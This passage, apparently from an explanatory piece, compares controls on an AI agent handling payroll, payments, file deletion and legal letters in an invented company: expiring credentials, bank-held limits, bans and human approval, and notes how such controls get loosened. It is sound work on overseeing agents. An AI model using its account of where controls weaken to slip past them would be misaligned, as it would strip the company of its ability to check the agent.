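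All three still depend on the control staying on, and a company can widen a permission, lift a ban or raise a cap. Terminal 3's credential helps because it covers one payroll cycle, so the agent loses its authority unless the director renews it, whereas an approval gate usually stays relaxed until someone remembers to tighten it. It also helps if the bank holds the limit, because an impatient clerk can't change it in the agent's settings.

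In the invented company, these controls would shorten the narrow list. Banning the agent from changing suppliers' bank details would leave those five daily changes to staff. If the file server blocked the agent from deleting anything without a backup, eight more requests would disappear. The remaining 27 requests, twelve large payments and fifteen letters threatening legal action, would take 81 minutes instead of two hours. Approval is still the best of the four controls for the letters, because only someone who opens the customer's account and finds that she paid last month can tell that her letter is wrong. A permission would let the agent send all the letters or none, a ban would stop the justified ones, and a cap would let through the first fifteen regardless of their content.
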